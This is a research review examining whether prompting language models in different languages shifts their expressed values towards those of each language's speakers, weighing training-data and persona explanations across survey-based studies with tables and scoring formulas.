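A model's answers might become more conservative in Arabic and still not resemble those of Arabic speakers. But if answers move towards the speakers' views on many questions and in many languages, the model has probably learned something about the people who use each language. Researchers usually test for this movement by comparing the model's answers with survey responses from a country where people speak the language, as AlKhamissi and colleagues did for Egypt and the United States.

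Comparing the shifts with speakers' beliefs is, on its own, a weak test of the two accounts. Both predict a match if the training data represents the speakers well. Both can also explain a mismatch, because the people who wrote the data may not be representative of speakers, and the persona may be a stereotype.

### Writers and populations

The World Values Survey (WVS) includes respondents who have never published anything, while a corpus gives more weight to people who write more. Some of the text in a language is also translated from other languages or written under censorship. A society's online presence seems to matter too. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* cites a finding that GPT-4o's ability to reflect a society's values correlates with that society's digital resources.

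Suppose that 70 percent of a country's adults agree with a statement, but only 40 percent of the relevant passages in the country's language support it. A model agrees with the statement 50 percent of the time in English. If its answers in the country's language exactly match the balance of views in those passages, it will agree 40 percent of the time, which is further from the population's 70 percent than its English answers were.

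If the model instead answers as a stereotyped speaker who agrees 95 percent of the time, its answer moves in the right direction but goes from 20 points below the population to 25 points above it. A researcher who measures only the distance from the survey would record a failure in both cases, even though one model matched its training text exactly and the other took on a persona.

### An early negative result

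In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked a single post-trained Anthropic model 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the WVS. For each question, they compared the probability the model gave each option with the share of a country's respondents who chose it, then averaged the similarity over all the questions.

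When the researchers asked the questions in English, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The researchers then had the model translate the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and native speakers among them checked the translations. Asking the translated questions did not bring the model's answers closer to those of the people who speak each language. In Russian, for example, its answers were still closer to American, Canadian and some European answers than to Russian ones.

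Naming a country had a much larger effect. When the researchers asked in English how someone from Russia would respond, the answers became most similar to those of Russians. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) reports a similar difference for image generators. Switching the prompt from English to Chinese changed no average value score by more than 0.09, while mentioning China changed one by about 0.3.

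But answers that match a country's views better on average can still exaggerate them on particular questions. One question asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. In English, with no country named, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8 percent, while about 31 percent of Russians and a similar share of Americans chose that answer. When the model was asked to answer as a Russian would, the probability rose to 73.9 percent, and its explanation cited Orthodox Christianity and traditional family values. The gap from the Russian figure grew from about 30 points to about 43. Durmus and colleagues suggest that the model may have had little text about particular countries, and so learned superficial associations between countries and values.

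Another example suggests that a language and a description of its speakers can have different effects. The question was whether people should be free to call publicly for violent protests, or whether the government should be able to stop them. Asked in English how someone from Turkey would answer, the model chose government control, as did 57 percent of the Turkish respondents, but it also mentioned deference to authority, a stereotype. Asked in Turkish, it chose free speech and called it a fundamental human right. This is only one example, so it is weak evidence against any version of the persona account in which the Turkish language and the words "someone from Turkey" evoke the same persona.

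The model's training offers a simpler explanation for the negative result. Most of its pretraining text was English, and the people who rated its answers were mostly North Americans. It may have been trained on too little Russian or Turkish text to mirror that text or to learn about the speakers from it. Durmus and colleagues also varied the amount of training on human ratings and, to their surprise, found no strong effect on whose opinions the model's answers resembled. That points towards pretraining as the cause, though only for this model.

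### Danish, Dutch and Portuguese

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, chose languages that could help show where a model's values come from. Danish and Dutch each have most of their speakers in one country. They reasoned that if cultural alignment came from pretraining text, a model answering in Danish should match Danes, even though Danish is a small, low-quality part of the corpus. If it came from post-training, which is mostly in English, the Danish answers should match Americans instead. They used Portuguese to test whether a model would match Portugal, Brazil, Portuguese speakers as a whole, or the United States.

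The researchers asked for opinions indirectly. They told a model to imagine a researcher interviewing ten representative citizens about a topic such as abortion, and to summarise what each of them said. The prompts named no country. A second model marked each imaginary citizen as for or against, which gave a percentage in favour for each of 35 topics. The researchers then compared the order of the topics, from least to most popular, with the order in survey data from each country. A correlation of 1 would mean the orders were identical.

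The study covered six models: three sizes of Google's Gemma and three OpenAI models up to GPT-4o. A model had a US bias in a language if its answers matched those of Americans better than those of people in the countries where that language is native. Five of the six had this bias in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. Larger Gemma models had less of it in Dutch, and in Danish it appeared mainly in the early models. No model matched any population well, and even the highest correlations were around 0.4.

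These results do not fit a simple version of either account. A Dutch prompt about "representative citizens" strongly suggests that the citizens are Dutch, so the persona account predicts Dutch opinions. The data-composition account predicts the opinions found in Dutch text, which are unlikely to be closer to American opinion than to Dutch opinion unless much of the text is translated. The amount of text doesn't explain the pattern well either, since Dutch has several times as many speakers as Danish and presumably more text.

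The reasoning about pretraining and post-training also overlooks the possibility that pretraining alone could explain why a model gives American answers in Dutch. Pretraining text is mostly English, so the model may have learned most of what it knows about people's opinions from English text.

Noise is a serious problem here. When Rystrøm and colleagues repeatedly resampled one country's survey respondents, the results correlated with one another at 0.66 to 0.84. A model's answers to differently worded prompts agreed much less, particularly outside English. In the study's regression, self-consistency predicted a model's match with a population far better than its ability in the language did, with a coefficient of 0.62. For the OpenAI models, the coefficients for language ability ranged from −0.19 in Dutch to 0.11 in English. But random noise lowers the correlation with every country, so it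 doesn't explain why Dutch answers leaned towards the United States in particular.

The measure is also fairly coarse. Correlations between the countries' own percentages are mostly between 0.7 and 0.95, so a model that resembles Americans will also largely resemble the Dutch. The measure uses only the order of the topics, so if a model became ten points more favourable to every topic when answering in Danish, its score would stay the same.

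Comparing Brazil with Portugal would not show which account is right, because both predict answers closer to Brazil's. Brazil has about twenty times as many people, so it probably supplies most of the Portuguese text, and an unknown writer of Portuguese is probably Brazilian. Rystrøm and colleagues plot the two countries separately but draw no conclusion about which the models match better.

### Eight languages and ten countries

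A larger study found that prompting models in a country's language usually brings their answers closer to the opinions of people there. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, tested eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 144 opinion questions from the WVS, using the survey's own translations into Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. They chose ten countries where the survey used only one language, because in a country like Singapore a respondent might have seen the questions in more than one.

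Each model had to give a percentage for every answer option. The researchers scored its match with a country as the average over all questions of

1 − W / (N − 1),

where N is the number of options and W is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps along the scale by which answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. On a four-point scale, a model that was one step too high for every respondent would score 0.67.

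They compared English prompts with prompts in the country's language under three conditions: no further information, an instruction to answer as a member of the country, and that instruction plus real survey results for five other questions. The country's language gave a better match in over 82 percent of the resulting 240 comparisons across the models and countries. The table gives the averages over the eight models for the first two conditions.

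| Prompt | Match with China | Match with Germany |
|---|---|---|
| English, no country named | 0.8124 | 0.8408 |
| Chinese or German, no country named | 0.8365 | 0.8608 |
| English, country named | 0.8357 | 0.8607 |
| Chinese or German, country named | 0.8593 | 0.8771 |

Changing only the language moved the average match with each country about an eighth of the way to a perfect match. This modest improvement varied between models. DeepSeek-V3's match with China rose from 0.7952 to 0.8471, while GPT-5's match with Germany fell slightly.

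Naming the country in English helped almost exactly as much as changing the language, as the persona account predicts. But the two changes can produce the same average by affecting different questions. The last row is harder to explain by persona alone. Once the prompt names the country, the language should add little, yet it still added 0.024 for China and 0.016 for Germany, compared with 0.024 and 0.020 when no country was named. The language might still be narrowing down the persona, but an effect this close to full size is surprising if that is all it does.

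Liu and colleagues mention several differences that might explain why they found an effect and Durmus and colleagues did not. They tested more languages and models, and they asked for percentages instead of using the probabilities of the answer labels, which tend to concentrate on one option. In the 2023 study, the model assigned a probability of 1.35 percent to preferring a strong economy over a good democracy, a preference held by 41 percent of Americans and 83 percent of Russians. When probabilities are that lopsided, changing the language may barely alter the model's scores. The two studies also set different standards, so a model whose answers move closer to Russian opinion in Russian but remain closer to American opinion could meet one and not the other.

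However, asking for percentages makes the model predict survey results instead of giving its own view. An extended version of the study, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), reproduces the prompt, which tells the model to answer "based on your understanding of how humans may respond". A model could predict that most Chinese respondents will agree with a statement and still disagree with it when a Chinese user asks for its view. The imaginary interviews in the study by Rystrøm and colleagues have the same problem. Both studies show how language changes the opinions a model attributes to people, and only indirectly how it changes the values the model expresses as its own.

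A high score can also mean that a country is close to the world average. When prompted in English, DeepSeek-R1 matched Slovakia and Mongolia surprisingly well. Liu and colleagues suggest that it learned about them indirectly, perhaps through regional media, and conclude that corpus size alone does not determine the match. But they also found that the average of all countries' answers matched Slovakia and Mongolia even better than DeepSeek-R1 did. The model may have given roughly average answers without knowing anything in particular about Mongolians. It is harder to explain that way why prompts in Chinese improved the match with China, because answers from people in China are unlike those from most other countries.

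The extended version reports that matching the prompt's language to the country works best when only one country uses that language, and suggests that a Spanish prompt may bring out the average opinion of Spanish-speaking countries. Both accounts predict this, because the training data mixes text from all of those countries and a Spanish sentence fits speakers from any of them. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) has a suitable design for testing this further, as it uses newer models such as GPT-5.4 and covers three countries each for Arabic, English and Spanish.

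In the same study, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the survey wave of 2017 to 2022 better than those of 2005 to 2009 and 2010 to 2014. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the recent views of the people who rate models' answers and to the growth of online text. A corpus thus represents a population's views at the time of writing, and much more of the text was written in recent years.

### Shifts in the opposite direction

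Some shifts move away from what speakers of the language believe. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models eight tasks that psychologists have used to compare East Asians with North Americans. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese company Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, along with an image generator from each company, in English and Chinese. They ran each task 100 times for each model in each language. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the American and Chinese models.

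| Measure | Pattern in people | Chinese prompt | English prompt | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in a generated landscape | More among East Asians | 10.71 | 8.91 | As in people |
| Objects mentioned in describing a scene | More among East Asians | 10.06 | 10.90 | Reversed |
| Blaming an individual for a problem at work | More among North Americans | 4.68 | 4.74 | As in people |
| Blaming the group or situation | More among East Asians | 3.05 | 2.93 | As in people |
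| Pairing things by relationship (seagull and sky) over category (seagull and dog) | More among East Asians | 7.10 | 7.04 | No clear difference |
| Wanting to feel excited | More among Americans | 4.12 | 4.52 | As in people |
| Wanting to feel calm | More among Chinese people | 4.72 | 4.93 | Reversed |

Hu and colleagues argue from these mixed results that models do not switch cultural frames as bilingual people do, because changing the language does not consistently bring out one culture. They propose that an English prompt makes a model more capable and more talkative, so it mentions more objects and more feelings of every kind. They call the resulting patterns "machine culture" and attribute them to mixed training data and post-training rather than to a stable set of values.

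The evidence for incoherence is weaker than it looks, because the "no clear difference" in the table for the pairing task comes from averaging two large shifts in opposite directions. ERNIE scored 5.30 in Chinese and 6.78 in English, clearly the reverse of the human pattern. Both models had the same number of runs, so the published averages imply that GPT-4o scored about 8.90 in Chinese and 7.30 in English, a shift of similar size in the human direction.

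The reversal in describing scenes may be mostly due to length. The finding in humans was that Japanese participants mention more of the background, but the researchers counted every object in a description, and longer descriptions usually contain more objects. *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models* (2025) looked at the style of descriptions instead, and found that GPT-4o, like people, described pictures more holistically in Japanese than in English. Grammar may partly explain even that. When the researchers translated Japanese versions of English captions back into English, the captions became more holistic, although the writers' view of the pictures had not changed.

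The ratings of feelings have a different problem. When asked in English how often it would ideally like to feel calm, ERNIE gave the highest possible rating in all 100 runs. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a "service persona", a relentlessly positive assistant produced by post-training. If they are right, a persona does shape the answers, but it overrides any persona of a Chinese or American speaker. Because ratings at the top of the scale cannot rise, this item also provides little evidence of how the language would otherwise have affected the answers.

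If some of the reversals are real, they would count against the claim that a Chinese prompt makes a model answer as an accurately drawn Chinese speaker. They would count equally against the claim that the model faithfully reproduces what Chinese people write, provided that Chinese writing shows the habits psychologists found in the laboratory. Supporters of the first claim can still keep a version of it by accepting that the persona is inaccurate, and supporters of the second can keep theirs by not assuming that Chinese writing shows those habits. Pairing seagulls with sky is also quite different from making a value judgment. And people switch frames only where a cue applies to the task, so uneven results do not by themselves show that models differ from bilinguals.

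Facts about Chinese speakers alone cannot explain the results of the pairing task. The same Chinese prompt moved GPT-4o and ERNIE in opposite directions, and ERNIE, which a Chinese company developed, moved away from the East Asian pattern. Either the two models were trained on different Chinese text, or they learned to represent the people who write it differently, or their post-training treated Chinese differently.

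## Do models trained on different mixes of languages shift differently?

GPT-4o and ERNIE differ in too many ways for their disagreement to show much about the effect of Chinese training text. A cleaner test is to train one model further on text in another language and check whether asking in that language now has a different effect. AlKhamissi and colleagues made the first direct comparison of this kind, between LLaMA-2-Chat, which Meta trained mostly on English, and AceGPT-Chat, a version of the same 13-billion-parameter model trained further on Arabic and English. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was trained mostly on English, and mT0-XXL, which is as large as LLaMA-2-Chat but was trained on a more balanced mix of languages.

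On the data-composition account, Arabic prompts should bring AceGPT-Chat's answers closer to those of Arabic speakers and do much less for LLaMA-2-Chat.

### An English model and its Arabic version

The researchers simulated the World Values Surveys conducted in Egypt and the United States. They chose 30 questions on subjects such as trust, migration and religion, and had ChatGPT write four paraphrases of each. Native speakers corrected a machine translation into Arabic. The researchers then selected 303 real respondents from each country, matching each Egyptian with an American of the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status.

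Every prompt described one of these people. For example, a prompt might tell the model to imagine being a married 46-year-old man from Fayoum, Egypt, with higher education and a lower-middle-class background, and to pick an answer that would convince readers he had chosen it. The model answered each paraphrase five times, and the researchers compared its most common answer with the real respondent's answer.

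They scored the comparison in two ways. The hard score is the percentage of exact matches. The soft score gives partial credit on questions with ordered options:

1 − |model's answer − respondent's answer| / (number of options − 1).

On a four-point scale, an answer one step away from the respondent's gets a soft score of 0.67 and a hard score of 0. The researchers left out cases where the Egyptian and American counterparts gave the same answer, since those cannot show whether a model distinguishes the two countries. The table gives both scores multiplied by 100.

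| Model | Egyptians, English prompt | Egyptians, Arabic prompt | Americans, English prompt | Americans, Arabic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.08 / 23.42 | 50.15 / 28.56 | 65.95 / 40.22 | 63.77 / 38.36 |
| AceGPT-Chat | 46.15 / 28.83 | 49.49 / 30.60 | 54.55 / 29.94 | 51.12 / 25.45 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 47.95 / 25.61 | 44.67 / 23.34 | 63.90 / 37.40 | 62.29 / 36.03 |
| mT0-XXL | 45.16 / 28.75 | 46.69 / 27.10 | 53.20 / 28.30 | 57.75 / 34.51 |

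Arabic prompts lowered LLaMA-2-Chat's soft match with Egyptians from 47.95 to 44.67 but raised AceGPT-Chat's from 46.15 to 49.49. The hard scores moved the same way, and the contrast remained when the researchers restored the cases they had excluded. But the effects are small. Moving one answer in ten one step closer on a four-point scale would produce a 3.3-point change, and a few of the 30 questions could account for it.

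AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute LLaMA-2-Chat's result to a lack of Arabic training data, which they say left it without knowledge of Egyptian culture. But when prompted in English, it had the best soft match with Egyptians of all four models. When prompted in Arabic, it made worse use of whatever it had learned about Egyptians from English text.

The model may simply have understood Arabic poorly. Its answers to paraphrased questions were less consistent in Arabic than in English (73.87 against 79.15, where 100 is perfect), and Arabic prompts also lowered its match with Americans. A model that misunderstands some of the questions would match both populations less well, whatever their values.

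AceGPT-Chat's results don't fit that explanation. Arabic prompts raised its match with Egyptians by 3.3 points and lowered its match with Americans by 3.4. If the further training had only taught it to read Arabic, Arabic prompts shouldn't have helped with one population and hurt with the other. It was also more consistent in Arabic than in English (66.66 versus 61.84), so poor comprehension probably doesn't explain the lower match with Americans. Arabic prompts also raised GPT-3.5's match with Egyptians and lowered its match with Americans. These opposite shifts are the study's best evidence that Arabic changed the views the models expressed, as well as how accurately they read the question.

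The further training also made the model match Americans less closely in English. AceGPT-Chat scored 54.55, against 63.90 for LLaMA-2-Chat. AlKhamissi and colleagues interpret this drop as a loss of some of the model's knowledge of American culture.

mT0-XXL fits neither account. With the most balanced training mix, it should have shown the crossing pattern at least as clearly as GPT-3.5. Instead, Arabic prompts improved its match with Americans more than its match with Egyptians, and on the hard score its match with Egyptians fell. A model can gain on the soft score while losing on the hard one by moving towards the middle of the scale, where it is never very far from anyone's answer. When the researchers included all the respondents' answers, mT0-XXL did better in the "wrong" language for both countries. They suggest that a model of limited size does worse in each language when it has to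 learn many of them. That could explain why its scores are low, but not why it predicted Americans better in Arabic.

### What the language adds once the speaker is named

Every prompt described the respondent, so the study also tested the effect of language with the persona held fixed. If the persona alone determined the answers, a man from Fayoum would be given the same opinions in both languages. But for GPT-3.5 and AceGPT-Chat, the language changed the match with Egyptians by about three points, even though the prompt stated the respondent's country, region, age, sex, class, education and marital status. This favours the data-composition account.

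This result favours the training-data explanation only slightly. The study had no condition without a persona, so we can't calculate what share of the original gap remained. The seven facts in the prompt also leave much about a person unspecified. For instance, a Californian who answers in Arabic may well come from an immigrant family. If the models made inferences like this, language could lower the match with Americans by changing the persona, even though the prompt had described one.

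Extra training on Arabic text improved AceGPT-Chat's match with Egyptians mainly when the model was prompted in Arabic. Compared with the related model LLaMA-2-Chat, its match in Arabic was 4.8 points higher on the soft score and 7.3 higher on the hard score, while in English it was 1.8 lower on the soft score and 3.2 higher on the hard one. On the persona account, the extra text should teach a model what Egyptians are like, and the model should be able to use that knowledge in either language. AlKhamissi and colleagues propose that the language of a prompt activates the part of the network that holds what the model learned in that language, and that models transfer such knowledge poorly between languages with different scripts. Better reading of Arabic probably also contributed to the gain.

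Prompting in Egyptian dialect would better distinguish the two accounts. The prompts were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, which Egyptians don't use in everyday conversation. AlKhamissi and colleagues expect dialect prompts to produce a closer match, provided the model has seen enough dialect. When the prompt doesn't specify a persona, both accounts predict this too, because dialect text mostly comes from Egyptians and also reveals that the writer is Egyptian. But if the prompt already says the speaker is Egyptian, the dialect should add little under the persona account and could still add a good deal under the data-composition account.

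On average, the models also matched men, older people, and people of higher class and education more closely than other respondents. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) similarly found that models' simulations disproportionately reflected particular subgroups when compared with more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Educated people may write more of the training text, and naming a poorer speaker in the prompt doesn't seem to correct for this fully.

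### American and Chinese models

Models from different countries offer another comparison, since a Chinese developer presumably trains on more Chinese text. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave psychological tests to GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, an earlier version than the one in the "machine culture" study. Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, describes tasks such as choosing between pairs of circles to show how close a person is to family or colleagues, and estimating how likely two fighting kindergarteners were to become lovers as adults. The researchers ran each measure 100 times in each language.

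In Chinese, both models chose circles that overlapped more, blamed situations more than personalities, and expected more change. The researchers describe the effects as medium to large by the standards of behavioural science and, according to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*, attribute them to cultural patterns in the training data. But the two models, one American and one Chinese, shifted in the same direction even though their corpora were presumably very different. Both the training-data and persona accounts can explain this if each model was trained on enough Chinese text by Chinese people. The result doesn't show that the proportion of Chinese in the corpus matters.

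The finding has also proved hard to reproduce. In *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) built similar tasks with 30 to 60 items each, instead of the original 4 to 21, and gave them to eight newer models, four of them Chinese. They found no overall effect of the prompt's language or the developer's country, although individual models shifted on particular tasks. *Nature Human Behaviour*, which published the original paper, declined their reply, saying the reply did not fundamentally challenge the paper's conclusions.

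Their study differed from the original in several ways. Sun and Wang wrote new test items because Lu and colleagues had not released theirs, and they required the models to justify each answer. In the task about blaming people or situations, they also told the models to respond as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. If the persona account is right, language should have little effect when the speaker is fixed, so that null result is not evidence against it. However, ERNIE, GPT and Qwen did shift on this task.

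Part of the disagreement may be statistical. A hundred runs of four logic puzzles can establish precisely how a model answers those four puzzles in two languages, but not how it would answer a fifth. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models scenarios in English and Russian, each with two defensible choices. One set of 112 scenarios measured how often a model chose emancipation over obedience, and another 112 measured how often it chose the secular over the sacred. Treating every response as independent, they found 11 of 22 differences between the languages significant after correcting for the number of tests. None of the differences remained significant when they treated each scenario as one observation.

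The shifts were small, averaging 0.029 and 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1. Russian prompts moved ten of the eleven models towards the emancipatory choice, but that choice was nearly always the second option on the list, so a slightly stronger tendency to pick the second option in Russian would produce the same result. The size of the shift did not correspond to the developer's country. Two models from the Russian company Yandex barely moved, while the four largest shifts came from two Chinese models and two versions of GigaChat, another Russian model.

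### Debate statements in English and Chinese

*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) uses topics people actually argue about instead of questions written for psychology experiments. Its 281 statements, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned", come from Kialo, a website for structured debates. GPT 4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 rated what agreement with each statement implies on six cultural dimensions proposed by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, and four people checked a sample of the ratings. The same models then listed arguments for and against each statement and said whether they agreed, in English and in Chinese. The researchers repeated this five times and kept the most frequent answer.

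Across four models and six dimensions, four of the 24 comparisons between the languages were statistically significant, and about one would be by chance. GPT differed on uncertainty avoidance (discomfort with risk and ambiguity) and long-term orientation (giving up immediate rewards for later ones). DeepSeek differed on long-term orientation and power distance (acceptance of hierarchy). Llama and Qwen did not differ significantly on any dimension, and no model differed significantly on individualism, achievement or indulgence.

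The significant shifts do not all move towards China's scores in surveys of people. On a scale from −2 to 2, GPT's long-term orientation rose from 0.18 in English to 0.64 in Chinese, in line with China's higher score in those surveys. DeepSeek's power distance fell from −0.22 to −0.43, meaning its answers were less accepting of hierarchy in Chinese, the reverse of the pattern in people. The significance results are also puzzling, because DeepSeek's shift of 0.09 in long-term orientation is significant but Qwen's shift of 0.55 is not. This could happen if a few statements caused Qwen's shift, but only 24 statements measure long-term orientation, so it would be unwise to rely on exactly which shifts were significant.

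Negru and colleagues conclude that models reflect the values of the country where their developers work, and that changing the language of the questions does little to alter this. The evidence for the first claim is weaker than it sounds, because they asked the American models in English and the Chinese models in Chinese, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the developer from that of the language. They also kept only the statements on which the two groups disagreed, which makes the groups look further apart than they are.

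Their own scores for individual models suggest a different grouping. On uncertainty avoidance in English, GPT and Qwen scored −0.67 and −0.74, while Llama and DeepSeek scored 0.07 and −0.11. On long-term orientation, GPT and Qwen both scored 0.18, and Llama and DeepSeek both scored 1.09. Each pair has one American and one Chinese model. *Faithful or evasive?*, a study of how Chinese and American models translate political texts, cites a similar earlier finding that such models cluster more by how their developers aligned them than by nationality.

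Training on more Chinese text doesn't reliably make a model more responsive to Chinese prompts. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) combined two prompt languages with instructions to answer as an American, as a Chinese person or as nobody in particular. In every combination, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5 stayed close to American survey answers and never came close to Chinese ones. The older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 responded to both the language and the instructions. In the study by Liu, Kaneko and Chu, by contrast, Chinese prompts clearly improved DeepSeek-V3's match with China, though its answers could still be closer to American ones.

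### Too many differences at once

None of these comparisons varies the language mix alone. GPT-3.5 and mT0-XXL differ in size as well as training data. Larger models usually write better in every language, and *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024) linked differences in values between models to how well the models generate text in general. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) found that skill still varies by language in recent models. When they judged values in text, GPT-5.2's accuracy differed by up to 26 percentage points between languages, and Claude Opus 4.6's by less than 12. A more detailed grading guide reduced these differences, so some of what looked like a difference in values came from how well the models understood the task.

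Models also have different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. A tokenizer built mostly from English may keep common English words whole but break an Arabic word into many fragments, which makes Arabic harder to learn from the same amount of text. *Camellia* (2025), a test of cultural bias in Asian languages, found that models did better in a language when their tokenizer covered more of its script. The authors treat that coverage as a clue to how much of the language was in the pretraining data, so differences in tokenizers may also reflect differences in training data.

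Developers rarely publish their training corpora, which can differ in more than the share of each language. Negru and colleagues favour post-training as the source of national differences because they think developers are unlikely to manipulate their pretraining text substantially. But *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's developers filtered text reflecting specifically American views out of the training data for DeepSeek-V2, and that the model then did worse on alignment tests focused on the United States. Even without filtering, a Chinese company and an American one may collect different English pages.

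LLaMA-2-Chat and AceGPT-Chat come closest to a fair comparison because they share a base model and a size, but they differ in post-training as well as language mix. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) describes the smaller AceGPT-7B as a model post-trained to represent Arabic-speaking culture. So when AceGPT-Chat answers more like Egyptians in Arabic, the cause may be Arabic web text or its developers' deliberate training.

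That paper tested AceGPT-7B but could not place it on a standard map of cultural values. Three Chinese Qwen2.5 models were placed among societies that prize self-expression, as Western models are. The paper concludes that the apparent Western bias of language models may come from the survey instrument more than from the training data. However, the instrument consisted of ten questions in English. A model that had learned Arab values mainly from Arabic text would have had little opportunity to express them, so the result doesn't contradict AlKhamissi and colleagues' finding with Arabic prompts.

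### Post-training that works better in English

Unequal post-training is the most serious of these confounds because it can create a gap between languages even if pretraining left none. Suppose a pretrained model agrees with some statement 60 percent of the time in both English and Arabic. Its developer then trains it, on English conversations, to agree only 30 percent of the time. If half of this change carries over to Arabic, the assistant agrees 45 percent of the time in Arabic. A researcher who tests only the assistant finds a gap of 15 points and may attribute it to Arabic text or to an Arab persona, although post-training created it.

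Anthropic suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with more data, which would be a gap of this kind. Such a gap would also explain why answers in less common languages sometimes look more traditional. If a company trains its assistant towards liberal positions and the training transfers poorly to other languages, the answers in those languages will be less liberal, whatever their speakers believe.

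Training only on English can change the values a model expresses in other languages. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) fine-tuned a model on Dolly, a general set of English instructions and responses, and then measured how much compassion it expressed. Its score fell from 61.9 to 18.7 percent in Portuguese and from 60.0 to 17.8 percent in Vietnamese. The exact figures are imprecise because the benchmark has only 84 items for all its non-English languages. But such large drops are hard to attribute to Portuguese or Vietnamese text, since the fine-tuning added none.

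Post-training also has no standard effect that researchers could subtract from every model. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base models, which have only been through pretraining, with their instruction-tuned versions on conflicts between cultural norms and personal preferences. Tuning made Llama much more likely to favour preferences and Qwen slightly more likely, while it made DeepSeek and Mistral follow norms more. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) found that how much a model picked up a value researchers tried to instil depended strongly on the stage of post-training, though all its experiments were in English.

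Comparing each base model with its own assistant, in both languages, would show where a gap comes from. If the base model already has the gap, on the same questions and in the same direction, it comes from pretraining. If the gap appears only in the assistant, post-training produced it, and which language's answers moved suggests how. In the example above, the English answers moved by 30 points and the Arabic ones by 15, which would suggest incomplete transfer. If only the Arabic answers had moved, and towards Egyptian opinion, the more likely cause would be Arabic examples in the post-training data. If the gap is large in the base model and shrinks in the assistant, post-training has partly overridden what the model learned about each language.

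That last pattern would follow from Kang and colleagues' view of post-training if language acts through the persona. But a data-composition account can also explain it if the developer trained the assistant to give similar answers in every language. The comparison is more useful for telling the effects of pretraining from those of post-training than for deciding between the data-composition and persona accounts.

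It is also hard to do, because base models often don't answer questions. AlKhamissi and colleagues wanted to include a model trained only on Arabic, but the ones available lacked proper instruction tuning and could not answer the survey. Researchers can instead present the question as part of a document, such as an interview transcript, and compare the probabilities of the possible answers. The transcript then has to imply the same kind of speaker in English and in Arabic, or it will introduce a persona of its own.

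## What happens when researchers vary only the training text?

Finished models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of their training text. A few research groups have instead trained models from scratch, changing only the text or the labels attached to it. Training is expensive, so these models are small, and the smallest are probably too weak to give meaningful answers to a survey. Researchers have therefore mostly looked for effects in how the models represent words or in which facts they choose.

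### English with and without a second language

Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Double Trouble*, asked whether learning a second language changes how a model represents concepts in English. They trained 40 models with the same architecture, tokenizer and training recipe, each with 310 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Some were trained only on English, and the others on English and one of eight other languages: Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German. The text came from BabyBabelLM, a collection that includes children's books, conversations between children and their carers, educational material and film subtitles.

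A bilingual model must train on either less English than an English-only model or more text in total, so the researchers controlled for each difference separately. Every bilingual model trained for 1,500 steps on English and 1,500 on the other language, about 50 million tokens each. They compared it with an English-only model trained for 1,500 steps, which matched the amount of English, and with one trained for 3,000, which matched the total amount of text. They ran both comparisons twice, once with models trained on the same English documents and once with models that had no English documents in common.

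Even when trained on the same text, two models differ if they start from different random numbers, known as seeds. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore also compared English-only models with one another and subtracted the average difference between them from every result.

Each model represents a word as a vector of 768 numbers, which gives the word a position in space. Two models can arrange their words in the same way but in differently rotated spaces, so the researchers used 3,000 common English words to calculate the rotation that best fitted one model's positions to the other's. They then compared where the models placed 1,000 concepts that they had not used for the fitting, using 50 contrasts that they had written beforehand, such as individualism and collectivism, sacred and secular, or white and red. For each contrast, they drew a line from one word to the other and measured how far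 along it each concept lay. A model that had also learned Chinese might, for example, place "wedding dress" nearer to red.

The disagreement between models A and B on contrast i is

Dᵢ = (1/1000) Σ_w |aᵢ(w) − bᵢ(w)|,

where aᵢ(w) and bᵢ(w) are the positions of concept w along the contrast in each model. The quantity of interest is the excess over seed variation,

ΔD = D(English-only, bilingual) − average D(English-only, English-only).

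If ΔD is zero, adding a language made no more difference than changing the seed.

| Held equal | English documents | Steps for the English-only model | Median excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | Same | 1,500 | 0.16 |
| Amount of English | Different | 1,500 | 0.18 |
| Total training | Same | 3,000 | 0.53 |
| Total training | Different | 3,000 | 0.32 |

The excess was positive for all eight languages in all four comparisons, though some confidence intervals were wide. It was close to zero in the vectors that enter the model's first layer, rose through the middle layers and fell towards the last ones. It was already present at the first saved checkpoint, after 500 steps.

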